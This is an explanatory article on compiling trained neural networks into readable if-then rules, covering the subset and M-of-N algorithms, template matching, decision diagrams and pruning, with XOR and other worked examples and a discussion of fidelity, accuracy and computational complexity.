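# Compiling trained neural networks into rules, and why it depends on sparse connections and binary activations

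## What it means to compile a network into rules

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Rule extraction tries to restate what a trained network has learned as if-then rules that a person can read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely matches the network's predictions. One family of methods, called unit-by-unit compilation, turns each processing element, or unit, of the network into one or a few rules, and connects the rules to one another as the units are connected.

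People wanted rules for several reasons. Users of a medical diagnosis system may want to see how it reaches its decisions before they trust it. Others hoped to apply what a network had learned to a related problem, or to learn something about the data. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an example of learning about the data. Towell and Shavlik started from biologists' rules for recognising promoters, the short DNA sequences that initiate the expression of a gene. They built a network from those rules, trained it and extracted rules again. The new rules no longer included any conditions about the twist of the DNA helix. One other learning system also dropped those conditions and a second seldom used them, so Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence about promoters rather than a quirk of their method. A later review, *Rule Extraction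 Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016), adds safety-critical systems, where engineers need to validate a network and trace its decisions.

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks before the current interest in explaining AI systems. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988, when Saito and Nakano published one for medical diagnosis. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, tried an algorithm on detecting wind shear from infrared sensors, and Towell and Shavlik developed their method on DNA data between 1991 and 1993. Many more papers appeared during the 1990s, but the field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did. It has picked up again in recent years.

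### Units, thresholds and rules

The processing elements of a network are its units. In the feed-forward networks that concern us here, numbers travel in one direction: input units hold the description of a case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight. A hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection and adds up the results:

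s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The unit then compares this sum with a threshold t, the value that s must exceed for the unit to switch on. (Towell and Shavlik call the threshold the bias. Craven adds a bias of the opposite sign to the sum, which comes to the same thing.) An activation function turns the difference s − t into the unit's own activation. The simplest one is a step: 1 if s exceeds t, and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, and for that it needs a function with a slope. So most of these networks used a smooth curve such as the logistic function,

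a = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t)),

which is close to 0 when the sum lies far below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold itself, and close to 1 far above it.

A literal is a true-or-false statement, such as "x1", or its negation, "not x1". A rule has literals as its conditions and another statement as its conclusion, and a conjunctive rule fires only when all its conditions hold. If activations of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, a unit with a step function behaves like a rule or a small set of rules. The conclusion is "this unit is on", and the weights determine which combinations of conditions are enough to reach it. An input with a positive weight appears in the rule unchanged, because it can only help switch the unit on, while an input with a negative weight appears with "not" in front of it.

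### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the function of two binary inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. No single threshold unit can compute it, so a network needs hidden units to do so. A single unit would have to stay off when both inputs are 0, which requires t to be at least 0, and switch on for either input alone, which requires w₁ and w₂ each to exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1.

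Two hidden units are enough to compute the XOR of binary inputs x1 and x2. The unit h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, and the output y fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. All the weights are 1 except the one from h2 to y, which is −1.

One true input makes the sum at h1 equal 1, which is above its threshold, so the rule for h1 is "if x1 or x2, then h1". The sum at h2 exceeds its threshold only when both inputs are true, which makes it 2, so the rule for h2 is "if x1 and x2, then h2". The sum at the output exceeds 0.5 only when h1 is on, adding 1, and h2 is off, subtracting nothing, so the rule for y is "if h1 and not h2, then y". Running all four possible inputs through the network confirms the rules.

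| x1 | x2 | h1 (x1 or x2) | h2 (x1 and x2) | h1 − h2 | y (h1 and not h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or. The rules also preserve the network's intermediate steps. The inputs reach the output through the hidden units h1 and h2, which are the conclusions of the first two rules and the conditions of the third.

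### What has to be true of the network

This account follows the description in Thrun's 1994 paper, *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Thrun wrote that most approaches published by then compile a network into rules of "equivalent structure", in which each unit becomes one rule or a small set of rules and its incoming weights become the preconditions. He added that sparse connectivity and binary activations make this easier. Ordinary training guarantees neither, so some of the methods rely on special training procedures, initialisations or architectures. Thrun objected that this excluded most of the networks people had actually built, especially those with distributed representations, where a concept is spread over many units and a single hidden unit rarely stands for anything that can be named.

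Sparse connections limit the number of input combinations that the rules must cover. Each unit in the example has a fan-in of two, meaning two incoming connections, so it has four possible input combinations. A unit with a fan-in of 20 has 1,048,576. Even if a computer can check them all, the resulting rules may be too many or too long to read.

Binary activations matter because, without them, rules read from the weights can misdescribe what the network computes. The first of Towell and Shavlik's two explicit assumptions is that, after training, every unit is near 0 or 1. Suppose the exclusive-or network keeps its weights and thresholds but uses logistic functions instead of step functions. With no input true, one true and both true, h1 is now 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, and h2 is 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62. The difference h1 − h2 never exceeds 0.25, so the output stays below 0.5 for every input. If 0.5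 is the dividing line between true and false, every input is classified as false. But reading the weights as before still gives the same three rules for exclusive-or.

Multiplying all the weights and thresholds by ten moves the hidden activations to within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and the rules are right again. Towell and Shavlik called the assumption "not particularly restrictive" because this sort of small change to the logistic function makes it nearly a step function. I am more cautious, though, about networks that have already finished training.

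In the example, steepening the function after training changed the network's answer on two of the four inputs, so it is safer to steepen it during training, while the weights can still adapt. Craven also objected that hidden units in trained networks often use graded values.

The second assumption is that training does not significantly alter what the units mean, which makes sense only if the units had meanings before training. Towell and Shavlik worked with knowledge-based networks, in which an existing rule set supplies the units, the connections and the starting weights. A hidden unit in the promoter network might therefore be named "minus35", after a region of the DNA. If training changed that unit's role, the extracted rule would have a misleading name, though the name would not affect what the rule computes. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable in the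 networks they examined, but they cited earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

In 1991, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* attributed both assumptions to almost every method of rule extraction. Two years later, they attributed only the first to almost every method. This seems right, because Saito and Nakano, for instance, had no prior names for their hidden units and wrote rules that led directly from inputs to outputs.

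### Describing the units or describing the whole

Whole-network extraction produces rules that go directly from inputs to outputs. For the exclusive-or network, they would be "if x1 and not x2, then y" and "if x2 and not x1, then y". These rules are correct, but they don't show that h1 and h2 exist. A network that computed exclusive-or in a different way would yield the same two rules.

Researchers call methods that extract rules at each unit "decompositional", methods that treat the network as a black box "pedagogical", and methods that inspect the units but report only how outputs depend on inputs "eclectic". Craven calls the first two kinds "local" and "global", which can confuse present-day readers because a local explanation now usually means an explanation of one decision. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some methods. Towell and Shavlik regarded Saito and Nakano's method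 as fundamentally similar to a search over the weights of single units, while Craven classed it as global because it tests each candidate rule by running inputs through the entire network. He classed Fu's method as local.

Craven and Hailesilassie also differ on which approach takes less computation. Craven considered the local methods usually less demanding, though less widely applicable, while Hailesilassie judged the black-box methods faster. They could both be right, because searching the connections of one unit is a smaller job than searching combinations of all the network's inputs, but local methods must repeat that job for every unit in every layer, and Hailesilassie had deep networks in mind.

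### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer, and researchers normally measure it on examples not used in training. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules. Towell and Shavlik admitted that this concept is ill-defined. In practice, people count the rules and the conditions in each rule, then check whether individual rules make sense.

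For the exclusive-or network with soft logistic units, the rules' accuracy and fidelity differ widely. The three rules give the correct exclusive-or answer on all four inputs, so their accuracy is 100%. The network always answers "false", which is correct on only two of the four inputs, so the rules' fidelity to it is 50%. The rules are therefore a better classifier than the network, but they are no use for understanding what the network does.

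Towell and Shavlik found a milder form of this in real data. One of their tasks was to find splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous genetic material when making proteins. Their method produces M-of-N rules, which fire when at least M of N conditions hold. On the training examples, these rules agreed with the network 93% of the time overall, 95% of the time when the network was right, and 31% of the time when it was wrong. High overall fidelity can therefore hide a poor match on the network's mistakes, which a person checking the network would most want to understand.

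On examples outside the training set, the same rules did slightly better than the network, but the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik suspected that extraction removes small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. They reported that an early advantage of the rules on the promoter task disappeared once they changed the training to reduce such overfitting. A rule set with perfect fidelity would have reproduced the network's errors too.

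If a network's units behave as steps, writing each one as "if the weighted sum exceeds the threshold", with all its weights, gives rules with perfect fidelity, because they are the network in another notation. Producing rules that people can understand is hard even for such a network. On the promoter task, a method that lists combinations of connections sufficient to switch a unit on produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. When Towell and Shavlik restricted it to about three dozen rules, few enough to print, the rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples. Their M-of-N method extracted nine rules from the same network, which had some 3,000 connections, but several rules still had numerical weights attached, and Towell and Shavlik described the result as "somewhat murky".

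## Turning one unit into rules

The simplest unit to convert has a step activation and inputs that are each 0 or 1. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and one could write a rule for each combination that switches the unit on. Most of those rules would include conditions that make no difference. A more useful rule specifies values for only some of the inputs, and it is correct if those values switch the unit on regardless of the other inputs.

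Such a rule can be checked by testing only the worst setting of the inputs it doesn't mention, which is the one that makes the sum smallest. In that setting, the unmentioned inputs with positive weights are 0 and add nothing, while those with negative weights are 1 and subtract their full weight. If the sum still exceeds the threshold, it will do so for every other setting of those inputs.

### Negative weights and the search problem

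A substitution gets rid of the negative weights. Suppose an input a has the weight −w, and let a′ stand for 1 − a, which is 1 when a is false and 0 when a is true. Then

−w·a = w·a′ − w

The connection therefore has the same effect as a positive weight w on the literal "not a", plus a constant −w. Moving the constant to the other side of the comparison raises the threshold by w. Doing this for every negative connection leaves only positive weights, and the new threshold is

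t′ = t + the combined size of the negative weights

For the output unit of the exclusive-or network, the substitution turns "h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5" into "h1 + (not h2) exceeds 1.5", so both literals must be true for the unit to activate.

Once all the weights are positive, a true literal can only raise the unit's total input, and a false one adds nothing. A set of true literals is therefore enough to switch the unit on if and only if their weights add up to more than t′. Turning the unit into conjunctive rules means finding the minimal sets of this kind, those that would no longer be enough if any literal were removed. Larger sets aren't needed because they only add unnecessary conditions to a shorter rule.

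Towell and Shavlik, citing Fu, pointed out that the signs of the weights make the search smaller. In principle, each input could appear in a rule unchanged, appear negated or not appear at all, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, or 59,049 for ten inputs. The sign of an input's weight rules out either the unchanged or the negated form, which leaves 2ⁿ conjunctions, or 1,024 for ten inputs.

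### The subset algorithm

The most direct method is to go through the sets of literals in order of size, which Towell and Shavlik called the subset method. Consider a unit A with inputs B, C, D and E, weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 1.5. Replacing E with "not E" makes all four weights 1 and raises the threshold to 2.5. One or two literals add up to at most 2, which is too little. Any three add up to 3, so all four sets of three are sufficient, and so is the full set of four. That makes five rules, but the one with four conditions is redundant. The other four are:

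- if B and C and D, then A
- if B and C and not E, then A
- if B and D and not E, then A
- if C and D and not E, then A

These are equivalent to the single rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A", which is shorter and makes it obvious that the four conditions are interchangeable.

The number of sets doubles with every added connection, so practical versions of the algorithm limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik considered a fixed limit risky because some problems need long rules. In one of their DNA problems, even the lowest safe limit could have required considering more than 100,000 sets.

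They limited the number of rules instead. Their program first searches the positive connections for sets whose weights add up to more than the threshold. For each set, it then searches the negative connections for combinations large enough to switch the unit off. The resulting rule requires the positive set to be true and every blocking combination to be false. In the example, B and C add up to 2, which is 0.5 above the threshold, and E can subtract 1, so the rule needs the condition "not E". B, C and D add up to 3, and E can only reduce that to 2, which is still above the threshold, so that rule needs no exception.

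Stopping either search early can cause errors. If the program misses some positive sets, the rules will fail to cover some inputs that switch the unit on, and if it misses some blocking combinations, the rules will fire on some inputs that leave the unit off.

### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik's own method looks for M-of-N rules directly. This form can still express the simpler kinds of rule, since M = N gives a conjunctive rule and M = 1 gives a list of alternatives. The method treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many of them are active, not track which ones. It has six steps:

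1. Cluster the weights. For each hidden and output unit, the program starts with every connection in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Average them. Every connection in a group receives the group's average weight.
3. Eliminate groups that don't matter. The program removes any group that could never change whether the sum exceeds the threshold. It also runs the training examples through the network with each group set to zero in turn, and removes groups whose absence never switches the unit on or off.
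4. Re-optimise the thresholds. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds by backpropagation, using an activation function at least five times as steep as usual.
5. Extract a rule for each unit, which compares the weighted counts of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify the rules, replacing the weights and thresholds with plain M-of-N conditions where possible.

In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik illustrated the steps on a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The connections from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2. Clustering and averaging turn these into three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1.

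The four small weights add up to 4.4 at most. If only one of A, C and F is true, the sum can reach 10.5, which is still below the threshold of 10.9. If two are true, they contribute 12.2, which exceeds the threshold without the small weights. The program therefore removes the small weights, since they never change the result. The threshold needs no adjustment here, so the extracted rule is "if 6.1 times the number true of {A, C, F} exceeds 10.9, then Z", which simplifies to "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z". This rule is also exact for the original, unaveraged weights. However, whether the small weights can be removed depends on the threshold as well as on the gap between the large and small weights. With a threshold of 10.4, one large weight and all four small ones would be enough to switch the unit on, so the program would have to keep the small weights.

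Simplification takes more work when two groups survive. Towell and Shavlik gave the example of a unit that is on when

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z})

Since only the two counts matter, there are 20 cases to check instead of 128 input combinations. The sums for the first few counts are enough to find the rules:

| Number true of {B, C, D, E} | None of {X, Y, Z} | One | Two | Three |
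|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

The smallest combinations of counts that exceed 10.0 give three rules:

- if 2 of {B, C, D, E}, then A
- if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}, then A
- if X and Y and Z, then A

Writing the same unit as conjunctive rules would take 19 of them: six pairs from the first group, twelve combinations of one condition from the first group with two from the second, and the set {X, Y, Z}. If simplification would produce more than five rules, the program leaves the weighted rule as it is, which is one way numerical weights end up in the final rules.

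The thresholds may need retraining because averaging the weights can change a unit's answer. In the example, two conditions from the first group exceed the threshold by only 0.2. Suppose the weights of B, C, D and E had been 4.96, 5.02, 5.20 and 5.22 before they were averaged to 5.1. B and C together would originally have contributed 9.98, which is too little to switch the unit on, but with the averaged weights they do switch it on. Retraining can reduce the network's errors after such changes, but it does not guarantee that each unit will behave as it did before.

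Towell and Shavlik described the subset algorithm as exponential in a unit's fan-in, the number of connections into it, and the M-of-N algorithm as approximately cubic. For a fan-in of 20, that means about a million steps compared with 8,000, ignoring constant factors. In M-of-N, clustering takes time proportional to the square of the fan-in, and elimination takes time proportional to the fan-in multiplied by the number of training examples. Retraining has no precise bound, but it is probably the source of the cubic estimate, because Towell and Shavlik cited Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation usually takes time proportional to the cube of the number of connections. They expected retraining to be fairly quick in practice, since only the thresholds change and the network usually has less than a tenth of its original connections by then.

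### Matching a unit to a template

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with possible rules, calculated what weights a unit would need to compute each one, and picked the rule whose weights were closest to the unit's actual weights. They called these ideal weights a template. For 0/1 inputs, the template for an M-of-N rule gives each condition a weight of p, or −p if it is negated, and gives every other input a weight of 0. The threshold is

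t = (M − number of negated conditions − 0.5) × p

For "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", M is 3 and one condition is negated, so the threshold is 1.5p. With p = 1, this is the unit from the subset example.

Trying every template would be slow, because a unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules and one with 20 inputs has over 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer found a shortcut that works when the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. For each M and N, they only need to consider the template that uses the N largest weights, with their actual signs, and they can skip it if its threshold has the wrong sign. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for 20. A formula then gives the value of p that brings each template closest to the actual weights. The method needs no training examples or retraining.

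Recoding the inputs of the seven-input unit Z as −1 and +1 halves its averaged weights to 3.05 and 0.55, and leaves a constant of 0.45 to add to the sum. The nearest template is "2 of {A, C, F}", with p = 3.05, which is the right rule. Its extraction error, Alexander and Mozer's measure of how well a template fits, is 4.8%. The error is the squared distance between the template and the actual weights, as a percentage of the squared length of the weight vector.

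No single M-of-N rule exactly matches the unit with weights of 5.1 and 3.5. Its nearest template, "3 of {B, C, D, E, X, Y, Z}", gives the wrong answer on six of the 128 inputs, when exactly two of B, C, D and E are true and X, Y and Z are all false. Its extraction error is only 2.7%, lower than for the rule that was exactly right. A template can be close to the weights and still misrepresent what the unit does, so fidelity has to be measured separately. Alexander and Mozer called the extraction error a "rudimentary" check. They also suggested looking at p, since a small value means that the unit's activations are probably not close to binary.

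Alexander and Mozer accepted that Towell and Shavlik's method would generally be more accurate, but questioned whether rules containing several numerical weights were really symbolic. On the promoter task, they extracted a single rule requiring five matches from a list of nucleotides. It classified 87.6% of the test examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for their network. The rule is much easier to read than a weighted sum, but substantially less accurate than the network. On a dataset of congressional votes, the rules did about as well as the network, with 95.9% accuracy against the network's 95.7%. They also extended the templates to some rules that combine an M-of-N condition with further conditions, such as "if x1 or x2, and not h, then y", which a single output unit can learn in a version of the exclusive-or network.

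Some networks have weights that need no matching. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes units whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose output is the weighted sum plus a bias, clipped to the range 0 to 1. If a unit has p positive and n negative weights, a bias of 1 − p makes it a conjunction and a bias of n makes it a disjunction. In both cases, the inputs with negative weights are negated. For binary inputs, the whole-number biases in between give the other M-of-N rules. The conjunction and disjunction biases also work for inputs between 0 and 1, but "and" and "or" then have their meanings from Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be partly true.

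A very different approach ignores a unit's weights and looks at when the unit is active. For a network trained on the board game Othello, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to each unit's activity and rewrites the tree as a list of conjunctive rules, with conditions such as "E2 is mine". This avoids searching the weights, but the rules are not guaranteed to hold for positions that weren't used to fit the tree.

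### Searching a tree of connections

In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger keep the subset algorithm's exact rules but make the search more efficient. Their units have activations of −1 or +1 and are on when the sum reaches the threshold. After making all the weights positive, they arrange the sets of inputs in a tree. The root is the empty set, each branch adds one input, and inputs with larger weights come first.

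For each set, the program calculates the lowest possible sum when all the inputs in the set are +1. It reaches this when all the other inputs are −1, so their weights count against the total. Two rules let it skip parts of the tree:

- If a set is sufficient, skip everything below it, because adding inputs would only produce redundant rules.
- If neither a set nor anything below it is sufficient, skip the branches to its right, because they contain smaller weights.

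One of their examples has inputs C, D, E and F with weights 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a threshold of 4. With no inputs fixed at +1, the lowest sum is −11. Fixing F raises it to −1, and fixing E as well raises it to 5, so {E, F} is sufficient. F and D give only 3, but adding C gives 5, so {C, D, F} is sufficient too. F and C alone are not enough. The program then tries the sets without F, starting with the largest weights. Even E, D and C together give only 1, so it can skip the rest. It finds both minimal sets after visiting nine of the tree's 16 nodes.

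The search still takes exponential time in the worst case. When Bader and colleagues tested units with random weights and up to 20 inputs, the program visited only a small fraction of the tree, but the number of visited nodes and the number of minimal sets both appeared to grow exponentially. An improved version visited about four nodes for every set it found, which suggests that most of the computation is due to the number of rules rather than wasted search.

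*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) later supported this. It shows how to explain a single decision by a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a step unit does. To find a shortest sufficient set of conditions, the method sorts the conditions by weight and takes the largest until the total is high enough. In one example, the classifier predicts whether a listener is young from which of four radio stations the listener likes. For one listener, the four conditions contribute 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the total must exceed 12.26. The first two add up to 12.33, so they are sufficient.

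Sorting is fast even for a very large number of inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues also showed how to list all the other minimal sets for a decision, with only a short computation between one and the next. Applied to the input for which every literal of a unit holds, their method would list all of the unit's conjunctive rules. Each rule is therefore easy to find, but there may be a huge number of them. For example, a unit that needs any ten of 20 equally weighted inputs has 184,756 rules.

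An M-of-N rule describes that unit in one line. The difference in length also appears in a benchmark where the task is to recognise robots for which exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Bader and colleagues' final description of the network has 15 conjunctive rules, one for each pair of attributes. Alexander and Mozer's description has two M-of-N rules, for "at least two" and "at least three", and a third rule that requires the first condition but not the second.

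### Compiling a unit into a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram is a kind of flow chart that tests one input at a time and ends in "on" or "off". In an ordered diagram, every route tests the inputs in the same order. Routes can merge when the earlier results no longer affect the outcome, which can make a diagram much smaller than a list of rules.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses these diagrams to represent single units. One example is a unit that is on when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Either A or B is enough if C is false, but both are needed if C is true, so the unit is equivalent to the rule "2 of {A, B, not C}".

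Routes merge because each answer changes only how much the remaining inputs have to contribute. In the unit for "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", if exactly one of B and C is true, both remaining conditions must hold, whether the true one is B or C. The whole diagram needs six questions. For the unit that requires ten of 20 equally weighted inputs, the diagram needs 110 questions, compared with 184,756 conjunctive rules.

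Merging is easy when the weights are equal, but with arbitrary real-valued weights, almost every combination of answers could leave a different amount still needed to reach the threshold. The general bound on the diagram's size is proportional to 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. Compiling a unit this way is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, however, the remaining amount can take only a limited number of values. The diagram's size is then at most proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the threshold and all the weights, ignoring their signs.

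Multiplying real-valued weights by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals turns them into whole numbers. Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this on a single unit that they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images, with one input per pixel. Its accuracy on the test images was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Low precision was enough for this task, but the test measured the rounded unit's accuracy, not how often it agreed with the original.

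Decision diagrams are more useful for answering questions about a unit than for reading. For instance, deciding from the weights whether an input can ever affect a unit is NP-hard in general. The M-of-N algorithm tries to solve an easier version of this problem when it eliminates groups. Once the diagram exists, a program can answer the question in time proportional to the diagram's size. But each route to "on" corresponds to a conjunctive rule, so writing the routes out separately can produce the long list of rules that the diagram avoided.

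## Reducing the number of connections into each unit

A unit with many incoming connections is hard to turn into rules. Too many combinations of inputs may switch it on, and many small weights may together change the result even if each matters little alone. Removing connections helps with both problems, but it also changes the network, so the rules may not describe the network that people wanted to understand.

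### How the number of rules grows

The number of rules can grow almost as fast as the number of sets of inputs to search, which doubles with every added connection. A unit that activates when any ten of its 20 equally weighted inputs are active has 184,756 conjunctive rules, one for each way of choosing the ten. If the threshold stays at half the inputs, a unit with ten inputs has 252 rules and a unit with 30 has 155,117,520.

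A better search algorithm could not shorten these lists. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler proved in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that if no rule contains a negation, removing everything redundant always leaves the same rule set, which is the smallest possible. Their result applies to a step unit if each "not x" is treated as a separate condition. All 184,756 rules are therefore necessary unless the rules can take another form.

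Real networks can have much larger fan-ins. Towell and Shavlik's promoter network takes a stretch of 57 nucleotides as input, with four input units for each position, 228 in total. Only one of the four units at each position is on at a time, but that still leaves 4⁵⁷ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴.

Saito and Nakano's limit of four conditions per rule makes the search much smaller. With 20 literals, only 6,195 sets have one to four members. They still got hundreds of rules for one output unit, and Towell and Shavlik warned that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". A limit can also hide a unit's behaviour completely. The unit that needs ten of 20 inputs is on for 59% of all input combinations, but four conditions are never enough to switch it on, so the program would return no rules.

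### When weak connections add up

In the M-of-N example, the unit Z had three strong connections with weights of 6.1, four weak ones with weights of 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9, and its rule was "2 of {A, C, F}". Now suppose that Z has ten weak connections instead of four. It can exceed its threshold in three ways:

- Two strong inputs contribute 12.2, which is enough without any weak inputs.
- One strong input contributes 6.1, so the weak inputs must add more than 4.8. Four of them add only 4.4, but five add 5.5.
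- With no strong inputs, nine weak inputs add up to 9.9, which is too little, but all ten add up to 11.0.

The rule is now "2 of the 3 strong inputs, or 1 of the 3 strong inputs and 5 of the 10 weak inputs, or all 10 weak inputs". There are 252 ways of choosing five weak inputs from ten, so the number of conjunctive rules is

3 + (3 × 252) + 1 = 760

The original unit had three. No individual weight has changed, so the size of a weight alone does not show whether its connection is negligible.

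Towell and Shavlik blamed this cumulative effect for most of the errors in extracted rules. Rules that omit weak positive connections miss some inputs that switch the unit on, and rules that omit weak negative connections fire on some inputs that don't.

How often such errors occur depends on the data. If all 8,192 combinations of Z's 13 inputs are equally common, the rule "2 of {A, C, F}" is wrong on 1,915 of them, or 23%. But if each strong input is true half the time and each weak input is true a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the rule is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

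### Finding the shortest rules for a whole network

Finding the shortest rules is harder for a whole network than for a single step unit. The technical report *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) discusses this subject.

This is difficult partly because a network can compute functions that have more than one irredundant set of rules. For example, the function that is true unless x, y and z all have the same value can be written as the three rules "x and not y", "y and not z" and "z and not x". It can also be written as "y and not x", "z and not y" and "x and not z". Lehmann and colleagues showed that the irredundant set is not always unique once rules may contain negations, so a program has to choose between alternatives.

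Finding the smallest set of rules for a function is hard even when its output is known for every possible input. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues gave a new and simpler proof that deciding from such a table whether k conjunctive rules are enough to describe the function is NP-complete. The table already has 2ⁿ rows for n binary inputs, so this difficulty comes on top of the table's exponential growth.

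*Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) proves a related result that starts from the network instead of a table. Deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer of threshold units. A program that always found the shortest rules would also answer this question, because a network that never outputs 1 needs no rules for that output.

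Limiting each hidden unit to a few inputs doesn't remove this difficulty. The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with at most three literals. A network can represent such a list with one hidden unit per clause and an output unit that turns on only when all the hidden units are on. Each hidden unit then has at most three inputs and three very short rules, and the output unit has one rule. It is still hard to find the shortest rules that lead directly from inputs to output, even though the rules for each unit are easy to write down. Sparse connections therefore help more with compiling units one at a time than with extracting rules for the whole network.

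### Pruning a trained network

Pruning means deleting connections from a network after training. Some methods instead penalise large weights during training, so that there is less to delete afterwards. A typical pruning procedure repeats five steps:

1. Estimate how important each connection is.
2. Delete the least important one, or a small batch.
3. Retrain the remaining weights, or only the thresholds.
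4. Measure how well the smaller network does on a set of examples.
5. Continue if the loss is acceptable. Otherwise, restore the previous version and stop.

If pruning removes all of a hidden unit's outgoing connections, the unit can be removed too, and an input with no connections left does not appear in the rules. NeuroRule, a method from the 1990s, prunes a network this way before extracting rules.

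The simplest measure of a connection's importance is the size of its weight. A more direct measure is how much the network's error rises when the connection is removed, but this takes longer to calculate because the program has to run the examples again for each candidate. With either measure, testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effect. The table shows what happens to the version of Z with ten weak connections as a program deletes them one by one, without retraining. The last column compares each version with the original unit on all 8,192 inputs.

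| Weak connections left | Conjunctive rules | Inputs with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 760 | 0% |
| 9 | 381 | 4.6% |
| 8 | 171 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 66 | 14.9% |
| 6 | 21 | 19.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 22.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 23.4% |

Each deletion changes the answer on at most 5.2% of inputs. A program that compared each version only with the one before it, and allowed a loss of 6%, would make every deletion. The program should therefore compare each version with the original network.

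Retraining can recover some of the loss. If all input combinations are equally common, the ten weak inputs contribute 5.5 on average. Deleting them and lowering the threshold by 5.5, to 5.4, turns the rule into "1 of {A, C, F}", which disagrees with the original unit on 14% of inputs instead of 23%. The match is still poor, but most errors are now cases where the rule fires and the original unit does not.

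The elimination step in Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method has a similar weakness. It tests groups of connections one at a time, so it can delete two groups when the unit needs at least one of them. Suppose a unit has inputs A, B and C with weights 6, 5 and 4, and a threshold of 9. In the training examples, either all three inputs are true or none is. When all three are true, the sum is 10 without B and 11 without C. Both sums exceed the threshold, so the test would delete both connections. The sum could then never exceed 6, and the unit would never switch on. The method's next step, retraining the threshold, can repair the damage in this case by moving the threshold below 6.

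#### Accuracy after pruning

A pruned network can be more accurate than the original. Towell and Shavlik described rule extraction as an extreme form of pruning and tested the idea on two of the MONKS problems, which are artificial tasks that involve classifying 432 robots. They started each network from a deliberately faulty set of rules and trained it on a growing share of the robots, until the network and the rules extracted from it classified all 432 correctly. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the extracted M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network to reach that accuracy.

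Whenever the rules were more accurate than the network, the network had classified its training examples perfectly. Towell and Shavlik attributed its errors on other examples to chance correlations it had learned through weak connections, which the M-of-N method removes. This is good evidence that deleting weak connections can improve a classifier. However, these rules no longer described everything the network did, so fidelity to the network matters as well as accuracy in deciding how far to prune.

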